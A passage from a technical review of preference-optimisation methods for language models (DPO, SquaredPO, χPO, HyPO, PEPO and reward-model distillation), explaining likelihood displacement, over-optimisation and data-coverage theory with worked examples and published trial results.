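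The remedies so far alter how the loss treats one member of the pair. SquaredPO alters the penalty on distance from which DPO derives its loss. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replaced the KL divergence with a more general measure,

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

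Here *f* is a function, not DPO-Shift's factor. Choosing $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the KL divergence, and the usual derivation then leads to DPO. Other choices of *f* give a loss of the same form, with $\beta f'(t)$ replacing each implicit reward.

They argue that this derivation is flawed because, as they prove, the same loss results if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. With that penalty, a response in the data incurs the smallest penalty when its ratio *t* is at the minimum of *f*. For the KL divergence, the minimum is at 1/*e*, about 0.37. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those in the data, the best policy reduces every response in the data to at most 37% of its original probability. The assumption is plausible because a prompt usually has two judged responses and a vast number of unjudged ones.

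Pipano and colleagues therefore require the minimum to be at 1 or above. They chose $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at exactly 1 and gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_w}{t_w} - \beta\,\frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right).$$

Unlike in DPO, each log-ratio has its own coefficient, β/*t*, which grows as the response becomes less likely. Pipano and colleagues interpret this as stronger regularisation for a preferred response whose likelihood has started to fall. They acknowledge that their condition is necessary for preventing displacement but that they haven't proved it sufficient.

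They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024, for four epochs on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole network. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's summaries with those of the model before training.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
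| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

χPO is a related method with another choice of *f*. The likelihood of the preferred summaries fell under both DPO and SquaredPO, but far less under SquaredPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred summaries that lost likelihood in the first epoch continued to lose it in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO the figure was 4.21%. The steady decline isn't universal, because when Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, the DPO figure was only 35.57%.

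This trial has two advantages over the others. It measured likelihood and quality in the same training set-up, and DPO's quality declined sharply. SquaredPO's output didn't deteriorate even though the preferred summaries became less likely, which contradicts the view that any fall in likelihood is harmful. The result is compatible with the idea that only a large fall does harm.

It is equally compatible with distance as the cause, because SquaredPO can reach a low loss without moving the model far. With β at 0.01, as in these runs, DPO needs a gap of 300 log units to reach a margin of 3. Under SquaredPO, the rejected response's log-probability only has to fall by about 4.3, because the coefficient β/*t* grows exponentially as it falls. After that, the loss is nearly flat and the pair has little further effect on training. Making the preferred response more likely can add at most 0.004 to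 the margin, because log *t*/*t* peaks at *t* = *e*.

The same arithmetic explains why the likelihoods still fall somewhat. Suppose the preferred response hasn't changed and the rejected one has lost 1 log unit. The margin is then 0.03. If both lose another log unit, the margin increases to 0.12, so the loss goes down. In the worked example, SquaredPO's loss would be almost zero even for the outcome in which the preferred response lost 10 log units. The formula therefore allows both likelihoods to fall, and it seems to limit the fall mainly by letting training on a pair finish early, which also limits distance. Pipano and colleagues compared likelihoods, win rates and benchmark scores, but not KL divergence, which could have tested this explanation.

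SquaredPO's win rates in the table stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, with margins of error of around 1 point. A model that never trained would score 50% against itself, so the method avoided damage but produced almost no improvement. DPO's score after one epoch was the highest in the table, although its lead over SquaredPO was within the margins of error. On two general benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, the scores after one epoch were nearly equal, with DPO slightly ahead. Pipano and colleagues point out that they used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so a better-tuned run might learn more.

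This trial gives a developer who trains for just one epoch no reason to prefer SquaredPO. Its advantage appears when training continues too long. That may still be useful, since a developer can't always tell when to stop, but extending the safe period is different from producing a better model.

### Likelihood terms in production models

Some developers adopted a likelihood term before most of these trials. Cho and colleagues trace the NLL term to three works from 2024, including Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, an open model with 340 billion parameters. Pipano and colleagues cite the same report among those documenting that both probabilities fall under DPO. The problem is therefore not limited to small models or artificial tasks, although the largest model in the trials above had only 8 billion parameters.

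The use of a likelihood term in a production model is weak evidence that a fall in the likelihood of good answers damages quality. The fall is easy to notice in a training log and looks like a fault, so developers may correct it as a precaution. A production run also combines many decisions about the data, learning rate, β, number of epochs and choice of checkpoint. If developers change several of these between versions, readers can't tell from the released model's quality how much the likelihood term contributed.

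## Data coverage and over-optimisation with and without a reward model

Over-optimisation occurs with a separate reward model, as in Gao's experiment, and without one, as in the DPO sweeps. One statistical account traces both to the same error, which is that training estimates a reward from a limited number of pairs. The estimate is poor for responses that rarely appear in those pairs, and the policy then moves towards the ones whose reward is overestimated. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish this from over-fitting because the problem is counterfactual, in that the data don't show how people would have judged responses that nobody compared. The account doesn't depend on a fall in the likelihood of the preferred responses, so it can help to decide whether that fall causes the damage or only accompanies it.

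### Single-policy and all-policy concentrability

The theory measures coverage with a concentrability coefficient. If the responses in the data come from a distribution μ, the coefficient of a policy π for one prompt is

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)}.$$

It equals 1 when the policy matches the data distribution and grows as the policy favours responses the data rarely contain. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with data probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.

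| Policy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Same as the data | 1 |
| Always A | 1/0.49 ≈ 2 |
| One third each | 6 |
| Always C | 1/0.02 = 50 |

Single-policy concentrability is the coefficient of one policy we want to match, such as "always A". All-policy concentrability is the largest coefficient among the policies the model could learn, which is 50 here.

The coefficient limits how much an error in the estimated reward can grow when the policy moves away from the data. If *e*(*y*) is the error for response *y*, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

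$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|e(y)|\big] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e(y)^2\big]}.$$

Suppose the estimate is exact for A and B but 1 too high for C. The mean squared error on the data is only 0.02, so the reward looks accurate. The formula caps the average error at 0.2 for "always A" and at 1 for "always C", where the actual error is also 1. More pairs of the same kind improve the estimate for C slowly, because out of 100 random pairs, about 48 would compare A with B and only about 4 would compare C with A or B.

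A trained policy's shortfall against a target policy is at most the sum of two such errors, one for each policy. The target's error depends on its own coefficient. The trained policy's error depends on which policy training produces, and this is often one that is given too high a reward. Without an extra safeguard, a proof has to allow for the worst policy, so it uses the all-policy coefficient. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to the coefficient, so in the example it would take about 25 times as many pairs to guarantee a result as good as "always A", even though the data cover A well.

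A guarantee that depends only on the target's coefficient removes this problem. The trained policy then does about as well as any policy that the data cover well, no matter how poor the reward estimates are for rare responses. If the reference model generated the data, its own coefficient is 1, so training cannot leave the model much worse than it started. Huang and colleagues therefore treat such a guarantee as a certificate of robustness to over-optimisation.

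A language model that always gave one particular long answer would have an enormous coefficient, but one that spreads its probability over many answers can have a small one. If a perfect judge picked the best of *n* samples from the reference model and no two samples tied, the coefficient would be *n*²/(2*n* − 1), or 2.3 for the best of 4 and 8.3 for the best of 16. The all-policy coefficient is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. If that response had a log-probability of −50, the coefficient would be about 5 × 10²¹, and a guarantee that depends on it would be useless.

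### What a separate reward model changes

A separate reward model trained on the same pairs has no more information about C than DPO does. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that RLHF and DPO both maximise the estimated reward as if it were exact.

With the same estimated reward and the same β, they also have the same optimal policy. Suppose the reference model generated the data in the example, A and B each have a true and estimated reward of 0.5, and C has a true reward of 0 but an estimated reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the probability of C from 2% to 75%, and the average true reward falls from 0.49 to 0.12.

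The two methods differ in what happens to responses that the reference model never produces. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can fail on these responses even when its implicit reward is almost perfect on the data. Their proof uses three responses, A, B and C, and the reference model divides all its probability between A and B. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1 this lowers both log-probabilities by 0.1, so A and B together lose 9.5% of the probability, which must go to C. Since the reference model never produces C, the trained model's KL divergence from it becomes infinite. The DPO loss doesn't prevent this, because lowering both rewards equally leaves the loss unchanged.

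RLHF avoids this failure because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so any samples of C would incur the penalty. The optimal policy must score at least as well as the reference model on reward minus penalty, and Song and colleagues use this fact to bound its KL divergence from the reference model. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, a policy can gain at most 2R in reward, so the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, so this assumption is realistic for RLHF, but DPO's implicit reward has no such bound.

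They conclude that DPO and IPO need global coverage, meaning that no policy the model could learn makes any response vastly more likely than the reference model does. RLHF needs this only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model.

The divergence is infinite only because the reference model gives C a probability of exactly zero, which language models don't normally do. If C had a probability of one in a billion, moving 9.5% of the probability to it would produce a KL divergence of only about 1.7, and the practical damage would depend on how bad C was. A limit on KL divergence doesn't guarantee good answers. The policy that gives C 75% has a divergence of 2.4, far below the limit of 20 for rewards between −1 and 1 at β = 0.1. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a bounded KL divergence can still make individual responses exponentially more likely.

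To test their explanation, they added this kind of KL penalty to DPO. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), samples responses from the model during training but doesn't need anyone to judge them. They trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries for one epoch and averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
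| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also did better than DPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers to general instructions, both methods raised the length-corrected win rate from 26.0%, DPO to 28.4% and HyPO to 30.7%.

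Because HyPO has no term that keeps the preferred responses likely, its results support the view that distance from the reference model causes much of the over-optimisation. The evidence is modest, since the smaller Pythia model's win rates had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across runs.

### χPO charges more for poorly covered responses

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, while the concentrability coefficient averages the ratio itself. In the three-response example, "always A" has a KL divergence of 0.7 and a coefficient of 2, while "always C" has a KL divergence of 3.9 and a coefficient of 50. The KL penalty is therefore less than six times as large for the badly covered policy as for the well-covered one, although the potential for error differs much more.

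Huang and colleagues propose χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), which adds a penalty on the χ²-divergence. Up to constants, this divergence is the concentrability coefficient. The change to the DPO loss is small. If *t* is the ratio of a response's current probability to its original probability, χPO replaces log *t* with *t* + log *t*:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,(t_w+\log t_w)-\beta\,(t_l+\log t_l)\Big).$$

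The method also clips the difference inside the brackets to a fixed range. The logarithm is necessary because a pure χ² penalty can make a probability exactly zero, in which case the derivation of the loss fails.

A larger β would also make DPO more cautious, but it wouldn't distinguish between well-covered and poorly covered responses. The table shows the optimal policies in the three-response example when one response has an estimated reward 0.5 above the other two.

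| Response with the higher estimate | Start | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.32 | χPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, well covered | 49% | 99.3% | 82.1% | 95.7% |
| C, poorly covered | 2% | 75.2% | 8.9% | 8.8% |

With β = 0.32, DPO limits C as much as χPO does, but it makes less use of the well-supported preference for A, which χPO can follow closely. More generally, if rewards span a range of R, the optimal χPO policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, while the KL penalty allows a factor of about $e^{R/\beta}$. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 11 and 22,000.

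Huang and colleagues also construct an example in which DPO does badly at every useful setting of β. A version with ten preference pairs has four possible responses. A safe response has a reference probability of 50% and a reward of 0.5, and a poor one has a probability of 40% and a reward of 0. Two rare responses have a probability of 5% each, and one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The model can represent only two reward functions, which differ in which rare response gets the reward of 1. There is about a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case both functions fit the pairs equally well. If training settles on the wrong one, the optimal policies at β = 0.1 are as follows.

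| | Start | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response | 50% | 6.3% | 72.4% |
| Overrated rare response | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

If training had settled on the right function, DPO would have scored 0.97 and χPO 0.62. If training were equally likely to choose the right or the wrong function, the average scores would be almost the same, at 0.50 for DPO and 0.49 for χPO. χPO protects against choosing the wrong function by giving up much of the gain from choosing the right one.

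The main theorem shows that χPO's shortfall against a target policy shrinks like $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$, where *n* is the number of preference pairs. It assumes that the reference model generated the responses, that the trained model can represent the ideal policy, and that rewards are bounded. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the Bradley-Terry model. To reach the stated rate, developers must choose β using the target's coefficient, $C^{\pi^*}$, which they don't know. Otherwise, the bound contains the square of the coefficient.

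χPO does not directly stop both responses in a pair from losing likelihood. Once both have become much less likely, each *t* is close to zero and the loss is practically that of DPO. In the first outcome of the worked example, with falls of 10 and 40 log units, the loss would again be 0.049. What χPO restrains is large increases in the probability of any response. The trial by Pipano and colleagues fits this picture of partial protection, since χPO's win rate declined far less than DPO's over four epochs but still ended slightly below 50%.

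### The fine-tuning loss as pessimism

Developers usually add an NLL term to DPO to keep the preferred responses likely. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead derive the same term by choosing the policy that does best against an adversary who picks the reward function.

1. For any policy, the adversary picks a reward function that fits the preference data reasonably well but gives that policy a low reward. The data largely fix the rewards of well-covered responses, so the adversary can mark down mainly the poorly covered ones.
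2. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the adversary minimises the policy's lead over a baseline policy and not its absolute reward. The baseline can be the distribution of preferred responses.
3. The policy maximises this worst-case lead, minus the usual KL penalty. Under certain conditions, the answer stays the same if the order is reversed, so that the adversary moves first and the policy responds.
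4. The best response to a fixed reward function is the reweighted reference model from the derivation of DPO. Substituting it turns the whole problem into a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

The coefficient η sets how much weight the adversary gives to lowering the policy's reward. When the preferred responses are the baseline, the added term is the familiar NLL term. On this reading, the term protects quality by making the policy rely less on rewards that the data don't support, which in the loss takes the form of raising the likelihood of the preferred responses. Liu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall against a target policy depends on how well the data cover the target policy and the baseline, not on coverage of every policy.

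In the theorem, η and β are both proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs, apart from a factor for the complexity of the reward functions. For a fixed set of reward functions, the weight on the NLL term should therefore shrink roughly as 1/N. The trial by Cho and colleagues used a constant weight of 1, which doesn't follow this rule, so mixed results at that weight are little evidence for or against the theory.

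The weakest step is the reversal of order in step 3. It holds if, for instance, the set of reward functions the model can represent is convex, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, DPO with a fine-tuning loss no longer has a guarantee based on single-policy concentrability.

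Their four-response example shows why. The model can represent only two reward functions, and the two corresponding policies both give the safe response a probability of 6.3%. The NLL term is the same for both, so it favours neither. If the model could also represent the average of the two functions, both rare responses would have an estimated reward of 0.5. The NLL term would then favour the policy corresponding to that average, which gives the safe response 83%.

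### PEPO's ensemble

χPO and the fine-tuning loss both require knowledge of the distribution that produced the responses. χPO assumes that it is the reference model, and the fine-tuning approach needs a baseline that the data cover. Barla and colleagues note that developers often train on responses from other models, including proprietary ones whose probabilities they can't compute.

The problem appears in an example with three possible responses, the second of which is the best. That response appears 93% of the time in the data, but the reference model produces it only 0.025% of the time and produces a worse response 99.95% of the time. The coverage coefficient of a policy that always gives the second response is therefore 1.1 when computed from the data but 4,000 when computed from the reference model. χPO uses the reference model, so it treats the response with the most support in the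 data as the most uncertain and chooses a worse one. χPO works well when the reference model matches the data. Real mismatches are probably milder, particularly if developers have first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses.

Their own method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models. It has three parts:

- Developers split the preference data into separate subsets and train one small adapter on each, using the same frozen base model. An adapter is a set of added parameters, so several of them take little extra memory.
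- Each adapter trains on a version of the DPO loss that aims for a slightly smaller margin. In the theoretical version, the target is what it would be if the preferred response had lost two additional comparisons. A record of 8 wins in 10 comparisons then counts as 8 in 12, which cuts the target margin from 1.39 to 0.69. With 80 wins in 100, the margin falls only from 1.39 to 1.29.
- To generate text, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any member gives a response and rescales the results to sum to one. A correction first puts the members' implicit rewards on a common scale.

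Suppose we ignore the correction, and one member gives three responses probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60%, while another gives them 55%, 43% and 2%. The minimums are 30%, 10% and 2%, which become 71%, 24% and 5% when rescaled to sum to 100%. The third response ends up with a low probability because only one member gives it a high one.

Exact sampling draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability. In this example, 42% of draws would be accepted. The rate could be far lower for long responses, because small disagreements accumulate over many tokens. Barla and colleagues therefore applied the rule token by token in their large experiments, which is faster but only approximates the policy their theorem covers.

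The theorem gives PEPO a guarantee based on single-policy concentrability without requiring knowledge of the data distribution. But it applies only to finite tables with a separate entry for every prompt and response, and its bound grows with the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound is too large to be informative for a language model. According to Barla and colleagues, finding a method that handles both general models and an unknown data distribution is an open problem. The ensemble members also share a base model, so they may make the same mistake about a response that none of them has seen, and taking the minimum would not correct it.

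### PEPO's tests

Barla and colleagues trained four open models on UltraFeedback, three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. They measured each model's win rate against its initial version on AlpacaEval 2. With DPO, the win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. With PEPO, it rose and then levelled off if its ensemble was large enough. Three members were enough for the Llama model and two for the 7B models. Adding more members for the 7B models made the results worse because each member then had less data.

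Stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't solve DPO's problem, because that checkpoint had a lower win rate than the best one. Higher validation losses tended to go with higher win rates. A better held-out fit therefore didn't reliably mean better writing, much as higher held-out accuracy didn't reliably mean a higher win rate in Rafailov's sweep.

They also compared PEPO with the two other pessimistic methods, using each method's best epoch.

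| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with fine-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to come only from the choice of test prompts. But the comparison uses each method's peak result, so it does not measure how well each method resists decline. Plain DPO is not in this comparison. PEPO also combines several models, which can improve results even without pessimism.

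PEPO may also be stable across epochs because its members move less far from the reference model. With three members, each trains on a third of the data, so at the same batch size it makes a third as many updates per epoch as DPO. Comparing the methods after equal numbers of updates, or at equal KL divergence, would help to separate this effect from that of pessimism.

### Whether the fall in likelihood is a cause or a symptom

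On the coverage account, preferred responses lose probability when the model assigns a higher reward to some other response. Whether this does harm depends on whether that response really is better. In Huang and colleagues' example with the wrong reward function, DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the preferred one, which they attribute to wrong extrapolation. But the safe response would have fallen from 50% to the same 6.3% if the extrapolation had been correct.

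Song and colleagues describe a case in which the likelihood of the preferred response should fall. Each of three responses has two numerical features, and the second response lies halfway between the other two. The data compare only the first two. Suppose the true rewards of the three responses are 1, 5.5 and 10, in that order. (The printed example lists the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the first response the best.) A model whose rewards are linear in the features can learn from the single comparison that the third response, which lies further in the same direction, is better still. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the unseen third response a probability of 98.9%, and the probability of the preferred response falls from 33% to 1.1%.

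Over-optimisation can also occur when the probability of the preferred response does not fall. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a policy starts by giving 45% probability to the preferred response, 45% to the rejected one and 10% to a worthless one that is not in the data. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the probability of the rejected response falls to zero, so a policy that gives 50% to the preferred response and 50% to the worthless one minimises the loss as well as any other.

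| Case | Preferred response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen response correctly rated (Song) | 33% → 1% | 5.5 → 9.9 |
| Rare response correctly rated (Huang) | 50% → 6% | 0.30 → 0.97 |
| Rare response overrated (Huang) | 50% → 6% | 0.30 → 0.03 |
| Unseen response gains by default (Liu) | 45% → 50% | 0.68 → 0.50 |

In these cases, the fall in the data's likelihood is at most an unreliable symptom. However, these cases describe policies with the lowest loss, which gradient descent may never reach.

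Song and colleagues tested the favourable case in a simulation. It had 100 responses with 16 features each, and the preference data covered only 50 of the responses. DPO made the preferred responses less likely and the best response, which was not in the data, more likely. The same happened when they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, so the fall in likelihood is not specific to DPO.

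With the shared features removed, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses, whose rewards could be anything. If each response had its own score and all scores started equal, plain gradient descent would lower that probability, so the rise probably depends on details of the optimiser or the model.

When DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.01 too low, the fall in their probabilities is the error itself, not just a symptom, and the probability they lose must go to C. A separate reward model with the same error would not cause this shift, because RLHF normalises the policy after the rewards are set and penalises it for producing C. Keeping the preferred response likely would correct this error directly, but it would block the improvement in the case where the unseen response is the best one.

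## Comparisons with explicit reward models and freshly sampled responses

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with learning from the scores of a separate, explicit reward model. They also asked whether a slight drop in performance in one of their experiments was due to over-optimisation.

Comparing DPO with RLHF can't settle these questions, because they differ in two ways. RLHF takes the reward from a separate network, and it scores responses that the model writes during training. Later experiments kept the preference data fixed and changed one of these at a time.

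| | Recorded responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | DPO and IPO | Iterative DPO that ranks new samples with DPO's own reward |
| Explicit reward | Distillation of a reward model into the policy | RLHF, online IPO, iterative DPO with a reward model |

### Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on the same pairs and counted how often each ranked new pairs correctly. They used Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and three training sets: UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogue pairs and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own training set and on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the results were:

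| Test pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| Other datasets | 63.5% | 66.3% |

The explicit reward won more than 90% of the comparisons on other datasets but only about half of those on the same dataset. It also did better when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed, with Llama-3-8B answering the UltraFeedback prompts.

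There were exceptions. With Gemma-2B trained on the Arena conversations, the implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit reward on UltraFeedback. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a test for reward models, it scored 73.6% and the explicit reward scored 62.0%.

Lin and colleagues tested whether a gap of about three points matters for training by continuing to train a Gemma-2B model that had already gone through DPO. For each new prompt, they sampled eight answers from the model, scored them with either the implicit or the explicit reward, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The initial DPO stage had raised the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 11.1% with the implicit reward and 13.9% with the explicit one.

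Fresh responses added about one point when the model ranked them with its own implicit reward, and replacing that reward with a separate reward model added nearly three more. The new prompts or the extra training could also explain the first gain. They are less likely to explain the second, because both runs used the same prompts and number of rounds, but the evidence is limited to one small model from 2024.

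### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the way the two rewards use words. An explicit reward model reads the whole response, condenses it into a hidden vector *h* and takes the inner product of *h* with a trained vector. If only that last vector trains, a step on one preference pair changes the reward of any other response *y* in proportion to

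$$\langle h_y,\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l}\rangle.$$

The reward depends on the words of *y* only through its hidden vector. Hidden vectors tend to encode meaning, so raising the reward of the preferred response should also raise the reward of a paraphrase.

The implicit reward is a sum over the log-probabilities of particular tokens. Its change also contains inner products between hidden vectors, but each is multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2, as in the displacement theorem for longer responses. The coefficient is positive when the two positions hold the same token. It can be negative when they hold different tokens that would both be plausible in either place. In that case, similarity between the contexts helps to lower the paraphrase's implicit reward.

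For example, suppose a model can answer a question with one of four words. The preference data favour "Yes" over "No", and the hidden vector stays fixed. One training step raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1.

| Answer | Before | After | Change in implicit reward (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 69.7% | +0.055 |
| Sure | 25% | 16.0% | −0.045 |
| No | 20% | 4.7% | −0.145 |
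| Never | 15% | 9.6% | −0.045 |

"Sure" means the same as the preferred answer, but its reward falls as much as the reward for "Never". An explicit reward model whose hidden vectors group answers by meaning would raise the reward for "Sure" and lower it for "Never".

For long responses, the claim that lost probability harms the model holds only if paraphrases lose probability too. In this example, one paraphrase loses over a third of its probability, yet the total probability of agreeing rises from 65% to 86%. So even a drop in a paraphrase's probability isn't enough to show harm.

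Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-token responses and fixed hidden vectors. The difference in implicit reward between two tokens that appear in no training pair never changes during training, so the implicit reward ranks such pairs no better than chance. The explicit reward eventually ranks a pair correctly whenever the widest-margin linear boundary between preferred and rejected training responses does.

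They then trained all the parameters of four small models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected responses were four ways of disagreeing. Both rewards ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the test used paraphrases, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

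An accuracy of 2% is much worse than the 50% before training, when every implicit reward is zero and ties count as half. Training therefore improved the fit to the recorded responses but made the fit to reworded ones much worse, which is over-fitting in the strict sense. The set-up was extreme, since every prompt used the same eight responses. The paper also concerns ranking and treats the fall in the reward of preferred responses as a separate problem, so it doesn't connect this over-fitting with likelihood displacement.

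On ordinary data the gap was smaller and sometimes reversed. Razin and colleagues trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of mathematics answers. To test sensitivity to wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. For the models trained on RewardMATH, they used another set of mathematics answers for the same purpose.

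| Training data | Test pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics answers | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

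The clearest result is on mathematics, where the implicit reward fell to the level of guessing when the answers took a different form. But explicit rewards do not always generalise better, since the implicit reward was ten points better when a model trained on general chat judged mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite on RewardBench's reasoning questions for Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback, where the implicit reward scored 71.7% and the explicit one 83.0%. The two papers also report conflicting results on held-out pairs from the training dataset. They used different models and settings, and Lin and colleagues chose their DPO settings for accuracy on held-out pairs, which may have narrowed the gap between the two rewards.

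### Learning to judge without learning to write

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This counters a rival explanation, that the implicit model has a harder job because it must do both. An implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so a response can have a high reward while remaining very unlikely. To give all correct responses a reward lead of δ over incorrect ones, the model never needs to raise their total probability by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If correct responses started with a total probability of one in a trillion, the model could rank them all above the incorrect ones and still almost never write one.

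They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but believed to be hard to find. Pythia-1B trained with the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs but did not produce any correct routes. The explicit version distinguished them in 98.0% of pairs.

Swamy and colleagues (2025) argued in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO usually does worse than RLHF because in many tasks good answers are harder to produce than to check. Razin and colleagues accept that this may explain differences in the quality of generated text, but not in ranking accuracy. They suggest that reliance on wording could be another reason DPO does worse. They also ruled out two smaller differences between the rewards as causes of the gap in ranking accuracy: the use of hidden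 vectors from the middle of a response and the comparison with a reference model.

### Distilling a reward model into the policy

If an explicit reward is more reliable, a developer can use it without sampling anything new. In the method of Fisch and colleagues, a reward model first trains on the preference pairs and then scores the responses in them. The policy trains to reproduce the differences between those scores:

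$$(\Delta r - m)^2,$$

where Δ*r* is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the margin. Like IPO, this loss gives each pair a finite target, but the target varies with the scores. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.5 in reward calls for a gap of 5 between the two log-ratios, and a difference of 2 calls for a gap of 20. Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising the loss gives the same policy as RLHF with the same reward, provided the training distribution includes every possible pair of responses. Ordinary datasets don't meet this condition, so both responses in a pair can still lose probability together.

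To prevent this, they also tried a penalty on the forward KL divergence from the reference model, which acts directly on lost likelihood.

In their main test, Fisch and colleagues introduced a misleading link between summary length and preference. A reward model labelled pairs of Reddit summaries and also served as the final judge. Longer summaries won 61% of these pairs. The researchers then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share won by the longer summary from 20% to 80%, and trained PaLM 2 XS, a Google model from 2023, on each set.

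When the longer summary won at most half the time, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO, and an ensemble of five reward models did particularly well. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model was best. DPO with only the forward-KL penalty did no better than the distillation methods, and Fisch and colleagues conclude that the distillation loss itself is important.

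These results help separate the possible causes of the decline. Distillation used the same responses as DPO, so fresh sampling can't explain its advantage. A finite target for the margin isn't enough to explain it either, because IPO also has one. The penalty that most directly protects likelihood helped less than better targets for the margin. However, the ensemble was built with knowledge of the flaw in the data, since its members trained on subsets with different preferences for length.

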